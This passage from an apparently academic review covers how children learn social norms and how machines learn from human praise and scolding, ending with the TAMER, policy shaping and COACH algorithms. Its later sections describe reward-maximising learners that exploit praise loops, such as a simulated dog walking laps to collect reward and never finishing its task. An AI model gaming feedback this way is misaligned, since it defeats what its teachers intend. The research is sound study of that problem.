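Partington and colleagues attribute the gap between people and the model to a prior favouring wide rules, but no single prior fits the adults' answers. To get from the model's prediction to 28% in the first row, a learner would have to start by thinking the wide rule more than 200 times as likely as the narrow one, while in the third row a ratio of about 2 to 1 is enough. The adults seem to have given the four violations together about as much weight as one. That weighting and a starting preference of 3 to 2 for the wide rule would produce 23%, 43%, 55% and 60%, fairly close to their answers. This is a rough account, because an average over hundreds of people can hide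 large differences between them. But counting the four violations as roughly one would be sensible, because one narrator chose them all for one video and may have kept pointing at the same group.

The wording may also have steered participants towards the wide rule. The experimenters said that the island had rules and asked participants to work out one of them, which suggests a rule for everybody on the island. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that adults and older children use proportions, but less convincing evidence that people have a general bias towards inclusive norms. It also gave learners an explicit and correct statement that a particular act broke a rule, which they seldom get at home.

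### When the examples disagree

The size principle in this form assumes that every example is correct. A single mistaken example outside a narrow rule would eliminate that rule, however strongly earlier examples supported it. Real learners get examples that contradict each other, and the best evidence on how they handle the contradictions comes from language learning.

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they called Simon, who learned American Sign Language only from his parents. They were also deaf but had not learned the language until their teens. Its signers build verbs of motion from parts, such as a movement for the path and a handshape for the kind of object, and late learners often get the parts wrong. Simon's parents produced the required movements correctly about 70% of the time. At seven, Simon got nearly 90% right, level with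 children whose parents had signed from birth. He did less well on handshapes, which his parents got wrong about half the time. It seems that he could make a pattern consistent when his parents followed it most of the time, but not when they followed it only about half the time.

One child's case does not show what caused the improvement, so Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught people a small artificial language. In it, a short word similar to "the" appeared unpredictably, with nouns in only some sentences. Adults who had heard the word in 60% of sentences used it in roughly 60% of their own. Children aged five to seven were much more likely to regularise, meaning that they used one pattern consistently.

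Adults can regularise too. In *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport replaced the missing words with several rare alternatives. As the number of alternatives grew, adults used the main form far more often than they had heard it. This input resembles Simon's, because people who half-know a language make many different mistakes. A learner with limited memory may forget the rare forms and keep the common one. If so, the child's weaker memory is an advantage.

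Whether regularising helps depends on where the inconsistency comes from. Suppose a father objects to shoes on the sofa on six occasions out of ten. If the rule is "never" and he was too tired to object on the other four, a child who regularises to "never" follows the rule, while one who copies the proportions breaks it 40% of the time. But if the rule applies only when the grandmother is visiting, and she was there on those six occasions, a child who learns "never" is wrong about the other four, having mistaken a real condition for the father's carelessness.

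The two cases produce the same number of objections, so the learner can't tell them apart by counting. It has to check whether the objections vary with something it can observe, such as who is in the room. In Hudson Kam and Newport's language the variation was random, so regularising it was harmless. Household corrections often vary for a reason, as when mothers give in more over mess than over hitting.

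Children who regularise can also settle on the wrong pattern. Some of the children in the 2005 experiment dropped the little word instead of using it every time. This danger is greater with corrections than with grammar, because adults let many violations pass. If a mother objects to one violation in four, a child who goes by her most frequent response will conclude there is no rule. Such a child would do better to give an objection more weight than a silence, as with reformulated plurals. Simon could learn from the majority because his parents were showing him the language, but a learner that depends on being told off has to reason from a minority of occasions.

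Children also don't treat a majority as decisive when people are openly making up a rule. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which three-year-olds and puppets tried to agree on how to play a game. Children enforced the result if everybody agreed, but not if anybody dissented, even when 90% were in favour. That is a much stronger pattern than the 60% in the grammar experiments, but learning an existing rule from imperfect speakers is a different problem from deciding whether a new rule has come into force. In the second case, dissent is a reason to doubt that it has.

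### Whom to believe

A learner can give more weight to people who have been right before, instead of averaging over everyone. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, introduced children to one speaker who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them incorrectly, such as by calling a ball a shoe. The speakers then gave different names for an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds asked the accurate speaker for the name and accepted that speaker's answer. Three-year-olds did not reliably do so, but they preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing them.

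In *Young children's selective learning of rule games from reliable and unreliable models*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2009) found that four-year-olds learned new games, as well as new words, from the model who had been reliable. When somebody then played a game differently, the children objected and said that it was wrong. They took the reliable model's way of playing as the correct one, which goes beyond learning names from that person or liking them more.

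In these experiments the child already knew what a ball was and could use that knowledge to judge whether the speaker was reliable. A child at home can judge an older sibling the same way when the sibling breaks rules the child has mastered. This check works less well when a parent is reliable on most matters but inconsistent about one, or when the child has only one adult to learn from, much as Simon had only his parents. And someone who names objects accurately may be a poor guide to what other people in the house will tolerate.

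Children also judge some claims by whether the speaker was in a position to know. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that older preschoolers rejected a person's claim to know where an object was when that person had not seen it being hidden. For norms, the equivalent would be asking whether a speaker has had any chance to learn the rules of the house. A visitor who objects to the wet cup has had less chance than a resident. The selective-trust experiments don't show whether children reason this way about norms, and their speakers made far more blatant mistakes than most that a child will meet.

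### What children bring to the task

The rational-learning account starts from a list of candidate rules and a prior probability for each. Theories of norm acquisition differ most on where these rules and priors come from.

One family of theories holds that children can infer rules from so little evidence largely because the human mind evolved to learn norms. The best-known version is Sripada and Stich's *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006). In their model, an inborn acquisition mechanism detects signs of a norm in people's behaviour, infers its content, and passes it to a second mechanism, which stores it and produces the motivation to comply and to punish offenders. Only the norms' content comes from the culture. To support the model, they argue that norms exist in every society, that they matter for survival, that children grasp them early and without teaching, and that people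 follow and enforce them even when they gain nothing by it.

Heyes replies that none of these facts requires a mechanism specific to norms. All societies face similar problems of cooperation and may have found similar solutions. Reading is important too, but it is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism specific to it. Early development would be evidence only if children knew more than they could have learned by that age, and adults unintentionally "leak" a lot of information through emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people. As for unrewarded enforcement, people in laboratory games do pay to punish strangers who have cheated somebody else, but in more natural settings they rarely punish such strangers when nobody is watching.

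Heyes's most direct objection is that people confuse what is common with what is right. A mechanism built to detect norms should not treat a behavior as a norm merely because it is common, but children and adults do. A defender could answer that inferring too many rules was useful to our ancestors because believing in a rule that doesn't exist, like the one about snail shells, does a child little harm. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions in which inferring too many rules helped and shows that people still do it in those conditions. Her demand for evidence seems fair, but it doesn't show that the defender's answer is false.

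In her own account, the early stages need only attention, memory and learning from reward, all of which other animals have. Explicit thought about what is allowed or forbidden comes later, and children build it from what adults and peers say. She explains the protests of three-year-olds by these simpler processes. On her reading, a child who has just seen an adult move an object in one way finds that way familiar and pleasant and another way jarring. The child may also have learned that adults approve of children who insist on the familiar.

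But familiarity alone can't explain the experiments. Children had seen the accidental action as recently as the deliberate one, yet they did not defend it. Schmidt and Rakoczy add that three-year-olds protest against a move in a game when the player claims to be playing that game, but accept the same move when the player has announced something else. Heyes can reply that children have learned from experience when copying earns approval, for instance when an adult acts without hesitation. This would explain why they didn't defend the accidental action, but it assumes that three-year-olds have already learned to tell deliberate acts from accidental ones and to treat them differently, which is much of what the account was meant to explain.

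The psychologist Elliot Turiel's social domain theory distinguishes between kinds of norms. Children see that a slap makes someone cry, and from such experiences work out that hitting is wrong whatever the rules are. Eating with the wrong fork has no comparable effect, so they treat table manners as a convention that the people in charge could change. Preschoolers' interview answers and behavior both support the distinction. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds protested against harm regardless of who caused it, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group.

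An account based purely on counting violations has trouble explaining why children apply rules about harm to everyone but the rules of a game only to insiders. A child may see someone scolded as often for hitting as for playing a game wrongly, so the counts would give no reason to treat the two rules differently. Those who favour rational learning can build this difference into the child's priors, so that the child expects rules about harm to apply widely. Partington and colleagues allow for this, and say that their results on ribbons and hats may not generalise to norms with moral content. But a theory that relies on such priors must explain where they come from, and the child's experience of other people's distress is a good candidate. The two accounts can then be combined, with social domain theory explaining the child's expectations and rational learning explaining how the child revises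 them from evidence.

Rational learning can also be combined with inborn knowledge. As Heyes notes, Nichols assumes that children inherit rich concepts such as agent, intention and cause, but learn moral concepts. He disputes the claim that children need a special bias or mechanism for norms. His evidence is reasonably good on how they learn a rule's scope, but much thinner on motivation. A child could use the formula to infer that a rule probably applies to Glerks, but the formula does not explain why the child should care when a Glerk breaks it.

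*A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* proposes that different mechanisms support different norms, and that these mechanisms vary from person to person. A child could learn to keep quiet in a library from frowns, not to hit from seeing a brother cry, and a rule of grammar from exposure alone. This is plausible, but it makes predictions harder to specify, and Schmidt and Rakoczy already complain that existing theories are too vague to test against one another. They suggest that rival researchers agree in advance on an experiment that would decide between their theories.

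Heyes proposes comparing what children know at a given age with what their surroundings could have taught them by then. If they know more than they could have learned, some of that knowledge must be inborn. The comparison would need recordings of everything a child sees, hears and gets away with. Home observations such as Dahl's capture only part of this.

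## How children learn from copying and from being told

Correction is a small part of what a young child sees and hears at home. Adults cook, fold towels and answer the door in front of the child, and occasionally they explain something. The child can learn norms by copying what people do or by listening to what they say, and each method can teach something the other leaves out.

A child who copies someone has to decide which parts of the action matter. From the age of two or three, children often copy every part, including steps that don't help achieve the goal. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and they disagree about whether it shows that children have misunderstood the task or have understood something about norms.

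### The puzzle box

The best-known experiment, reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), compared children with chimpanzees. It used two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. An adult removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a metal rod into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. The adult then opened a door at the front, put the rod in there and pulled out a reward. The barrier was visible only in the clear box, so nobody watching the opaque one could tell that the first half of the procedure was useless.

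Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds from Scottish nurseries tried both boxes. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who started with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
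| Children who started with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless step until they could see that it did nothing. Those who started with the clear box hardly ever copied it. The children copied it with both boxes.

Horner and Whiten tried to make sure that the children were not just pleasing the adult. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told them to do whatever they thought necessary, left the room and filmed them with a hidden camera. The children typically put the bolt and the door back before calling her, so she could not have told from the box what they had done. The comparison between species is weaker, because both the children and the chimpanzees watched a human, so only the children saw a member of their own species. Still, according to *Evidence for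 a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), researchers have since found over-imitation in human adults and in several cultures, but not in other apes.

### A mistake about causes

One explanation for why children copy unnecessary steps is that they misjudge how the object works. They live among devices whose workings they cannot see, so it makes sense for them to assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object is necessary. *The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) proposes that children make this assumption automatically, even when they can see that a step does nothing.

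An experimenter first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. He tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur, then praised children who said that the feather had been unnecessary. Next he opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again using useless steps, and left the child alone with it. Children who had watched him performed those steps far more often than children who had not. Those who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest. Warning another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", and telling them to leave it out, made no significant difference.

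The explanation also makes the risky prediction that children should not mistake a step for a cause if the adult performs it on a separate object, since even babies expect one object to move another only by touching it. The same 29 children watched an adult do something useless to one half of a puzzle object and something useful to the other half. Many children copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves, but when the halves stood apart, they performed it no more often than children who had not watched the adult. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one object and two small groups.

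### The proper way to do it

Children might instead know that a step is useless but think it is part of the activity. Football has rules like this: players must not carry the ball into the goal, even though that would be easier. Children would copy the step under either explanation, so psychologists also watch how they react when somebody else leaves it out. A child who thought the step caused the reward to come out would have no reason to object once it comes out without the step.

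Kenward (2012) reported that children criticise a puppet for leaving out a useless step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, then tested whether the framing of the demonstration affects such protests. In their study, 95 children, aged three or five, played three games. In one, an adult performed a useless step, turning a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. She told some children that she was going to "ring the bells". She showed the others the bell first, then said she would do something else, called "daxing", which drew attention to the method. Later a puppet rang the bell twice, once with the useless step and once without.

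Every child copied a useless step at least once. When the puppet left the step out, children objected in 29% of trials, usually in words such as "you must do it like this". They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. They objected more often when the task had been called "daxing" than when it had been called "ring the bells". That difference remained when Keupp and colleagues counted only objections made after the bell had rung, when the child had just seen that the step was unnecessary.

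The children kept copying even though the clock hand was on a separate box, which contradicts the result with the two halves. The results may differ because Lyons and colleagues had trained the children in their study to look for silly steps, which may have led them to see the task purely as getting a toy out. The normative explanation can also account for why the warning failed, since a child who thinks a step is the proper way to do something may not count it as silly.

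All of the children copied the step, but only about half ever objected to the puppet. Some of those who didn't object may have been shy. Others presumably copied the step without believing that everyone had to do it, so copying alone is poor evidence that a child has learned a norm.

Other findings also count against the idea that children copy unnecessary actions simply because they are mistaken about causes. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, which used familiar objects, 62% of children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as more irrational than did those who had left it out. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children copied a useless step less often, and criticised others less for leaving it out, when the step destroyed something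 valuable that belonged to somebody else.

Children's copying also depends on who is watching. McGuigan and Robertson (2015), in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, found that children rarely copied useless steps from another child until they had seen more children perform them, and even then not in private. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, and finds this hard to explain by social motives. Probably no single explanation covers every case, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy conclude in their 2018 review. The protests are the best evidence that some over-imitation is norm learning.

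Copying useless steps can help a learner pick up norms, because many customs contribute nothing to the task at hand. A robot that watched people enter bedrooms and copied only the steps needed to get through the door would not learn to knock. One that copied everything would learn to knock, but it would also pick up incidental habits, such as humming on the way in, without distinguishing them from the customs people expect it to follow.

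### Demonstrations meant for the learner

Adults often signal that they are showing a child something by looking at the child, using the child's name and saying "Look!" According to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy (2009), children take what follows such signals as general knowledge about the world, not just as a fact about the object in front of them. In experiments by Butler and Markman, preschoolers learned what a new object could do and then received identical objects that did not work. They kept trying longer if an adult had demonstrated the function for their benefit than if the adult had merely used the object on purpose.

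Butler and colleagues applied this idea to norms. An adult used a stick with a paddle to push a building block across a board into a gutter, either as a lesson for the child or alone at another table. Five puppets then took turns lifting the board so that the block slid down. As the previous section mentioned, those of the 48 three-year-olds who had received a lesson enforced the demonstrated way for longer, but only by one puppet. Both groups protested about equally against the first puppet. Against the second, the children who had received a lesson made an average of 0.42 protests in normative language over two games, and the others made 0.13. The groups did not differ significantly for the remaining three.

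The adult who gave the lesson had played with the child beforehand, while the adult at the other table was a stranger, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. At most, a lesson seems to make three-year-olds somewhat slower to give up a norm they would have inferred anyway. Giving it up was also reasonable, since by then several puppets had done things differently and only one adult had done them the first way.

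### "We" and "I"

A demonstration, even one meant as a lesson, doesn't show who else has to act that way, but a speaker can indicate this with a pronoun. *From "me" to "we"* (Orvell and Gelman, 2022) describes an online experiment with almost 150 American children aged four and a half to nine. Two cartoon children explained a new board game. One said what "I" do next, and the other said what "we" or "you" do next, with "you" meaning anyone. Participants were about twice as likely to judge a move correct when they heard it with "we" or "you" as when they heard it with "I". Younger and older children responded alike, and "we" and "you" worked equally well.

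The children had little besides the pronoun to go on when they said which move was right, so the experiment shows that they notice it but not how much weight they give it against other evidence. Li (2022), in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, reports an effect on what children do themselves. Children aged three and a half helped a woman or a six-year-old girl set up a tea party, and went along with her choices more often when she presented them as norms than as personal preferences. A norm might be "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of plate", and a preference "For my tea party today, I feel like using this cup." The pronoun may not have caused the difference, because the norm sentence also contains "always" and "this kind of".

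That first sentence states the scope of the norm, which a learner could not get from watching somebody pick up a plate. It specifies the occasion, the place and the kind of object, and it implies that other people do the same. But Dahl's home visits showed that parents seldom speak this way, and a bare command leaves the scope as unclear as a demonstration does.

"We" is also easy to misuse. A resident can say "we don't put cups there" when nobody else minds, and a child or robot that takes the "we" literally will be misled. Orvell and Gelman give a worse example, in which someone excuses a lapse with "We all cheat sometimes."

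### What learners read into a lesson

Children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) summarise a 2011 experiment on this in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*. A knowledgeable adult taught some children one function of a toy, while other children saw an adult who did not know the toy produce the same effect by accident. The children who were taught explored the toy less.

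When a teacher shows a child only one function of a toy, the child can sensibly infer that the toy has no others. Suppose the child starts out thinking it equally likely that the toy has one function or several. If a good teacher always shows the function of a single-function toy, but shows only one function of a many-function toy one time in five, then after a lesson showing one function the odds are 5 to 1 that the toy has only one. Seeing someone discover a function by accident is much weaker evidence, because that person may have missed the others. The inference goes wrong when the teacher is hurried or knows the toy less well than the child supposes.

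The 2020 study applies similar reasoning to a teacher who asks a neutral question instead of stating new information. A child guesses which of two cups hides a sticker, and an adult who knows the answer asks, "Is that your final guess?" Suppose such adults dislike discouraging children, so they say "correct" after 80% of right guesses but "incorrect" after only 30% of wrong ones, and otherwise ask the neutral question. The question then follows 20% of right guesses and 70% of wrong ones, so a child who hears it should think the guess is 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as right. If the adult doesn't know where the sticker is, the child learns nothing from the question. In the study, four- and five-year-olds changed their answers more often when the adult knew.

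Such a child learns more from a careful teacher but is easier to mislead. Bonawitz and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Krahenbuhl, Blades and Eiser in which children changed over a quarter of their answers when an interviewer repeated the questions. Their answers became less accurate as a result. A parent who asks "are you sure?" just to check may talk a child out of a correct answer.

None of these experiments taught children a mistaken norm, so they don't show how readily a child would accept one. Four-year-olds do discount speakers who misname familiar things, but a parent's mistakes about norms are rarely that obvious. Less exploration may do less harm with norms than with toys, since a child who experiments with hitting can hurt someone. The greater risk is that the learner takes the examples in a lesson for the whole rule. A robot told "we knock on bedroom doors" knows more about the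 scope of the custom than one that has only watched people knock. But if it assumes that a knowledgeable teacher would have mentioned any other doors, it will enter the bathroom without knocking.

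## Whether praise and scolding work as rewards or as messages

When parents give a toddler a sticker for using the toilet, they may intend it as a reward that the child will want to earn again, or as a message that using the toilet was the right thing to do. Both lead to the same behaviour for a single act, but they can lead to different behaviour in a task with several steps. Anyone who writes a learning algorithm therefore has to decide whether the machine should treat praise as a reward or as a message.

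A machine that treats praise and scolding as payments is a reward maximiser. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the feedback it can expect later:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f* + γ × (the best total available from the next situation onwards)

Here *f* is the feedback for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A learner that treats feedback as messages takes praise as evidence that the action was the one the teacher wanted in that situation, and scolding as evidence that it was not, rather than adding the feedback up.

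### A dog that walks in circles

For *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people online to train 24 cartoon dogs in a yard laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1). The 24 moves covered every possible step, so the responses show what each person would have given a dog for any route.

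Suppose an owner praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, and the dog takes this route from the start of the path:

| Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

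Each lap brings the dog back to its start with four praises and two scoldings, a net reward of 1. Walking straight home earns four praises, a reward of 2, and ends the game. One lap before going home raises the total to 3, and two laps raise it to 4. A reward maximiser that gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore keep doing laps and never go home. A learner that treats the same feedback as messages learns that the path is right and the garden is wrong, and walks home.

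For this lap, 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that added up to a net reward, and the average was +1.20. They can't have expected the scoldings to deter the dog, because 35 of them said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

Perhaps people think of treats and shocks as rewards and punishments but of words as messages, and the scale confused them by mixing the two. A follow-up by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested this by giving 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one. The feedback from 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second contained a profitable loop.

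The dog falls into the trap only if it gives enough weight to future rewards. From the last tile before the house, it can go in and be praised once more, or it can cut through a corner of the garden, rejoin the path and then go in. With the same rewards as before, the detour is better when γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ is more than 2, which requires a γ above about 0.74, and a dog with a lower γ would go straight home.

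Harsher punishment would not easily solve the problem. The short detour returns the dog to the same tile after one punishment and three praises, so the dog comes out 0.5 ahead even if the punishment is a shock. It would work better for the owner to stop praising the steps along the way and reward the dog mainly for reaching the door. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser.

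Seventeen participants praised any step that ended on the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither reading predicts. A learner that maximises reward could earn praise at every step by pacing up and down the path. A learner that treats praise as a message would also have trouble if it took praise to mean "this is the correct next step" when the participant meant "you are allowed to be here". Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route, or that they expected it to recognise path and garden as kinds of ground. Many norms only limit how people may pursue their goals, so people teaching norms may more often mean "you are allowed to be here".

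### Training one dog for longer

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the trainers did, walked home perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step lap on day eight. This time 24 of the 37 gave a net reward for the lap, and the average fell to +0.67, partly because people had begun to praise correct steps less.

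The 2019 follow-up gave 41 people a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the lap. Their average feedback for the lap was +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence in these studies that praise and scolding work as rewards, since an owner who keeps cutting the praise eventually leaves no net reward for walking the lap. But a reward maximiser could have discovered the lap long before then, and someone who is sending a message also has less reason to repeat it once the dog has understood.

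In both experiments the dog only appeared to learn. In the last part of the 2019 study, 540 people trained real algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that read feedback as messages. Most participants saw a dog, while a third saw Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. People could teach the whole task to the algorithms that read feedback as messages. The reward maximisers learned to keep to the path but often failed to go in at the end, because they went back for more praise.

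Ho and colleagues found no sign that people cut their praise for intermediate steps more when a learner was exploiting it than when it wasn't. In one of the dog experiments, people gave more praise to the reward maximisers that planned ahead, which were the hardest to train. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward at the door and punished wrong turns could train all six algorithms, so the reward maximisers could learn the task, but not from the feedback people naturally gave.

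These experiments are much better evidence of how people teach than of how children or dogs learn. No real child or dog took part, and the simulated ones had no wishes of their own, whereas a real dog gets tired and hungry. The reward and message readings also overlap. Ho and colleagues point out that praise probably works as a sign for "right" partly because it is pleasant, and that people would struggle with a code in which a shock meant "well done".

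### When the praise stops

The two kinds of learner also differ in what they do after the teacher leaves. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to share when he is out of the room, and the habit should fade. If she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new from his silence and can keep sharing.

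She may conclude from that information that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, in which case the habit should eventually fade if no friends appear. Or she may come to like sharing for its own sake, which psychologists call internalisation. She would then look for new ways to share, even ones her father never praised.

Some evidence suggests that children keep up a behaviour after the rewards for it end. In a 2011 experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. The rewards may have worked by getting the children to taste the vegetable more often, so this is weak evidence that the children understood the rewards as messages. Home studies also find that four- and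 five-year-olds follow some of their mothers' rules when the mother is away, and that milder, less frequent feedback is associated with more internalisation. But as with inconsistent discipline, the child may be influencing the mother.

A learner that treats scolding as a message can also learn about actions it has not yet taken. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair next to a kitchen counter with a shiny butcher's knife on it, and his mother scolds him. If he works out that she objects to where the climb was leading, he also learns not to climb on the counter or touch the knife. A child who only connects the scolding with what was nearby might just as easily learn to avoid the refrigerator. Working out the mother's objection requires some grasp of what she had in mind, and Ho and colleagues argue that this is why other animals seldom teach with reward and punishment. The closest case they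 found is the female cowbird, which responds to some of a male's songs with a wing stroke, and he then sings those songs more. The comparison with other animals rests largely on a lack of observed cases, and brief acts of teaching are easy to miss, as the studies of forager parents showed.

### Understanding a punishment and accepting it

If punishment works as a message, it need not hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. Participants readily looked for the message behind a punishment, and expected others to learn from it only to the extent that they could infer the message. A reward maximiser would ignore a punishment that did not reduce its reward. But if punishment works as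 a message, a frown can enforce a norm even when the person frowning has no power over the offender.

Most of those findings concern what people expect, and people may be wrong about what changes behaviour. The same limit applies to Mott and Solomon (2025), who compared punishment directed at an action with punishment directed at the person. When recipients mistook one for the other, participants' predictions of the recipients' later behaviour followed the punishment the recipients believed they had received, not the one they had received.

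A child can also understand a message and reject it. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, proposed that internalisation depends first on whether the child perceives the parent's message accurately, and then on whether the child accepts it. A boy sent to his room for hitting his sister may think he was punished for making noise. Or he may know what his father meant but think it unfair because she hit him first. More punishment might make the message clearer in the first case, but could make him more resistant to it in the second. *Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary on the proposal, suggested that it best suits middle childhood and adolescence, and pointed to emotional reactions and other early processes in younger children.

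Whether a learner accepts the message of a punishment depends on what they already think of the person who punishes. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which participants watched an authority punish somebody in an imaginary society. Their earlier beliefs about the authority, and about how wrong the act was, affected how much the punishment changed their minds. *What people learn from punishment* suggests that a model of this process could help explain why authorities sometimes go on believing that they acted out of justice while the people they punished go on believing that they did little wrong.

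When a visitor says "bad robot," a household robot has to work out both what the visitor means and whether the visitor knows the house rules. Engineers have mostly worked on how robots can interpret what people mean.

### TAMER

The first attempts used human praise as the reward in standard reinforcement learning, like points in a video game. One was Cobot, a 2001 program that learned from the users of an online chat world. Ho and colleagues call the results of this approach "spectacularly disappointing". Trainers created loops that the machine could repeat to collect reward, and they often stopped giving feedback once it behaved well, after which it unlearned what they had taught it.

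In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, which avoids the loops by considering only the next signal. The machine acts, and the trainer presses a button for good or bad. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over the machine's actions in the preceding moments. From these examples it learns to predict the trainer's signal for any action in any situation, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to setting γ to 0 in the formula above. On the last tile before the house, TAMER would predict +0.5 for going in and −0.5 for the garden, so it would go in. Knox and Stone's trainers taught it to play Tetris passably within a few games.

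TAMER relies on the trainer to account for an action's later consequences in each signal, and to give the same action the same signal over time, which people often fail to do. Suppose a robot has been putting wet cups on bare wood. When it first uses a tray instead, the relieved owner gives it +0.5. Later it learns to use the draining board, which is better still, but the owner's praise for that fades to +0.2 as it becomes routine. TAMER now predicts more praise for the tray, so the robot goes back to using it.

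Another drawback of the short view is that TAMER learns which steps people like, but not that the house was the goal, so it cannot plan a new route if somebody blocks the path. In 2015, however, Knox and Stone showed that a trained machine could look ahead if the task never ended. Suppose the dog returns to the start each time it reaches the house. Going home then earns 2 every four steps, while the short loop through the garden earns only 1, so the dog does better by going home. This works for tasks that a designer can restart at will, but a household task such as making dinner is hard to restart.

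### Policy shaping

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each signal as a label on the action. The machine counts how often the teacher has called an action right or wrong in a given situation, and converts the difference between the two counts into a probability that the action is the best one there, using an assumed rate of teacher error. If the machine also learns from rewards in its environment, it multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience, so an action needs support from both sources to rank high.

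If the machine treats praise and scolding as labels rather than rewards, the dog gains nothing by running a second lap to collect more of them. A treat counts no more than a "good dog". When the teacher stops responding, the label counts don't change, so the machine keeps what it has learned.

The method works well if the teacher compares every action with one fixed idea of the best behaviour and makes mistakes at a steady rate. Griffith and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher that met these conditions. The owner of the cup-carrying robot doesn't meet them, because the praise for the tray meant "better than before". Policy shaping records that praise as "right", and the owner has to outweigh it with later scoldings. The 17 participants who praised every step on the path would cause a similar problem, because steps towards the house and steps away from it would receive the same label.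 The method also counts feedback separately for each situation, so in its basic form it needs fresh feedback for each table in the house.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues, whose group included Ho and Littman, built COACH in 2017 around the teacher's changing standards. They had found that whether people praise or scold an action depends partly on how the learner has been behaving. COACH therefore treats the signal as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the learner's usual behaviour:

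*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

In this formula, *Q* is the long-run value of taking action *a* now and behaving as usual afterwards, and *V* is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Both measure value in the task the teacher has in mind, not the amount of praise.

Suppose a dog reaches a fork where taking the path is worth 1 and entering the garden is worth 0. If it takes the path half the time, its usual value is 0.5, so taking the path deserves +0.5 and entering the garden deserves −0.5. Once it takes the path nine times out of ten, its usual value is 0.9, so taking the path deserves only +0.1, but entering the garden deserves −0.9. If it always takes the path, that choice deserves no feedback.

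COACH makes the robot's last action more likely after a positive signal and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the signal's strength. It keeps no table of expected praise, so the robot does not go back to the tray when praise fades, and silence leaves its behaviour unchanged. If the signals are advantages, the method converges on a policy that no small change would improve, although a very different policy might be better. MacGlashan and colleagues also used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

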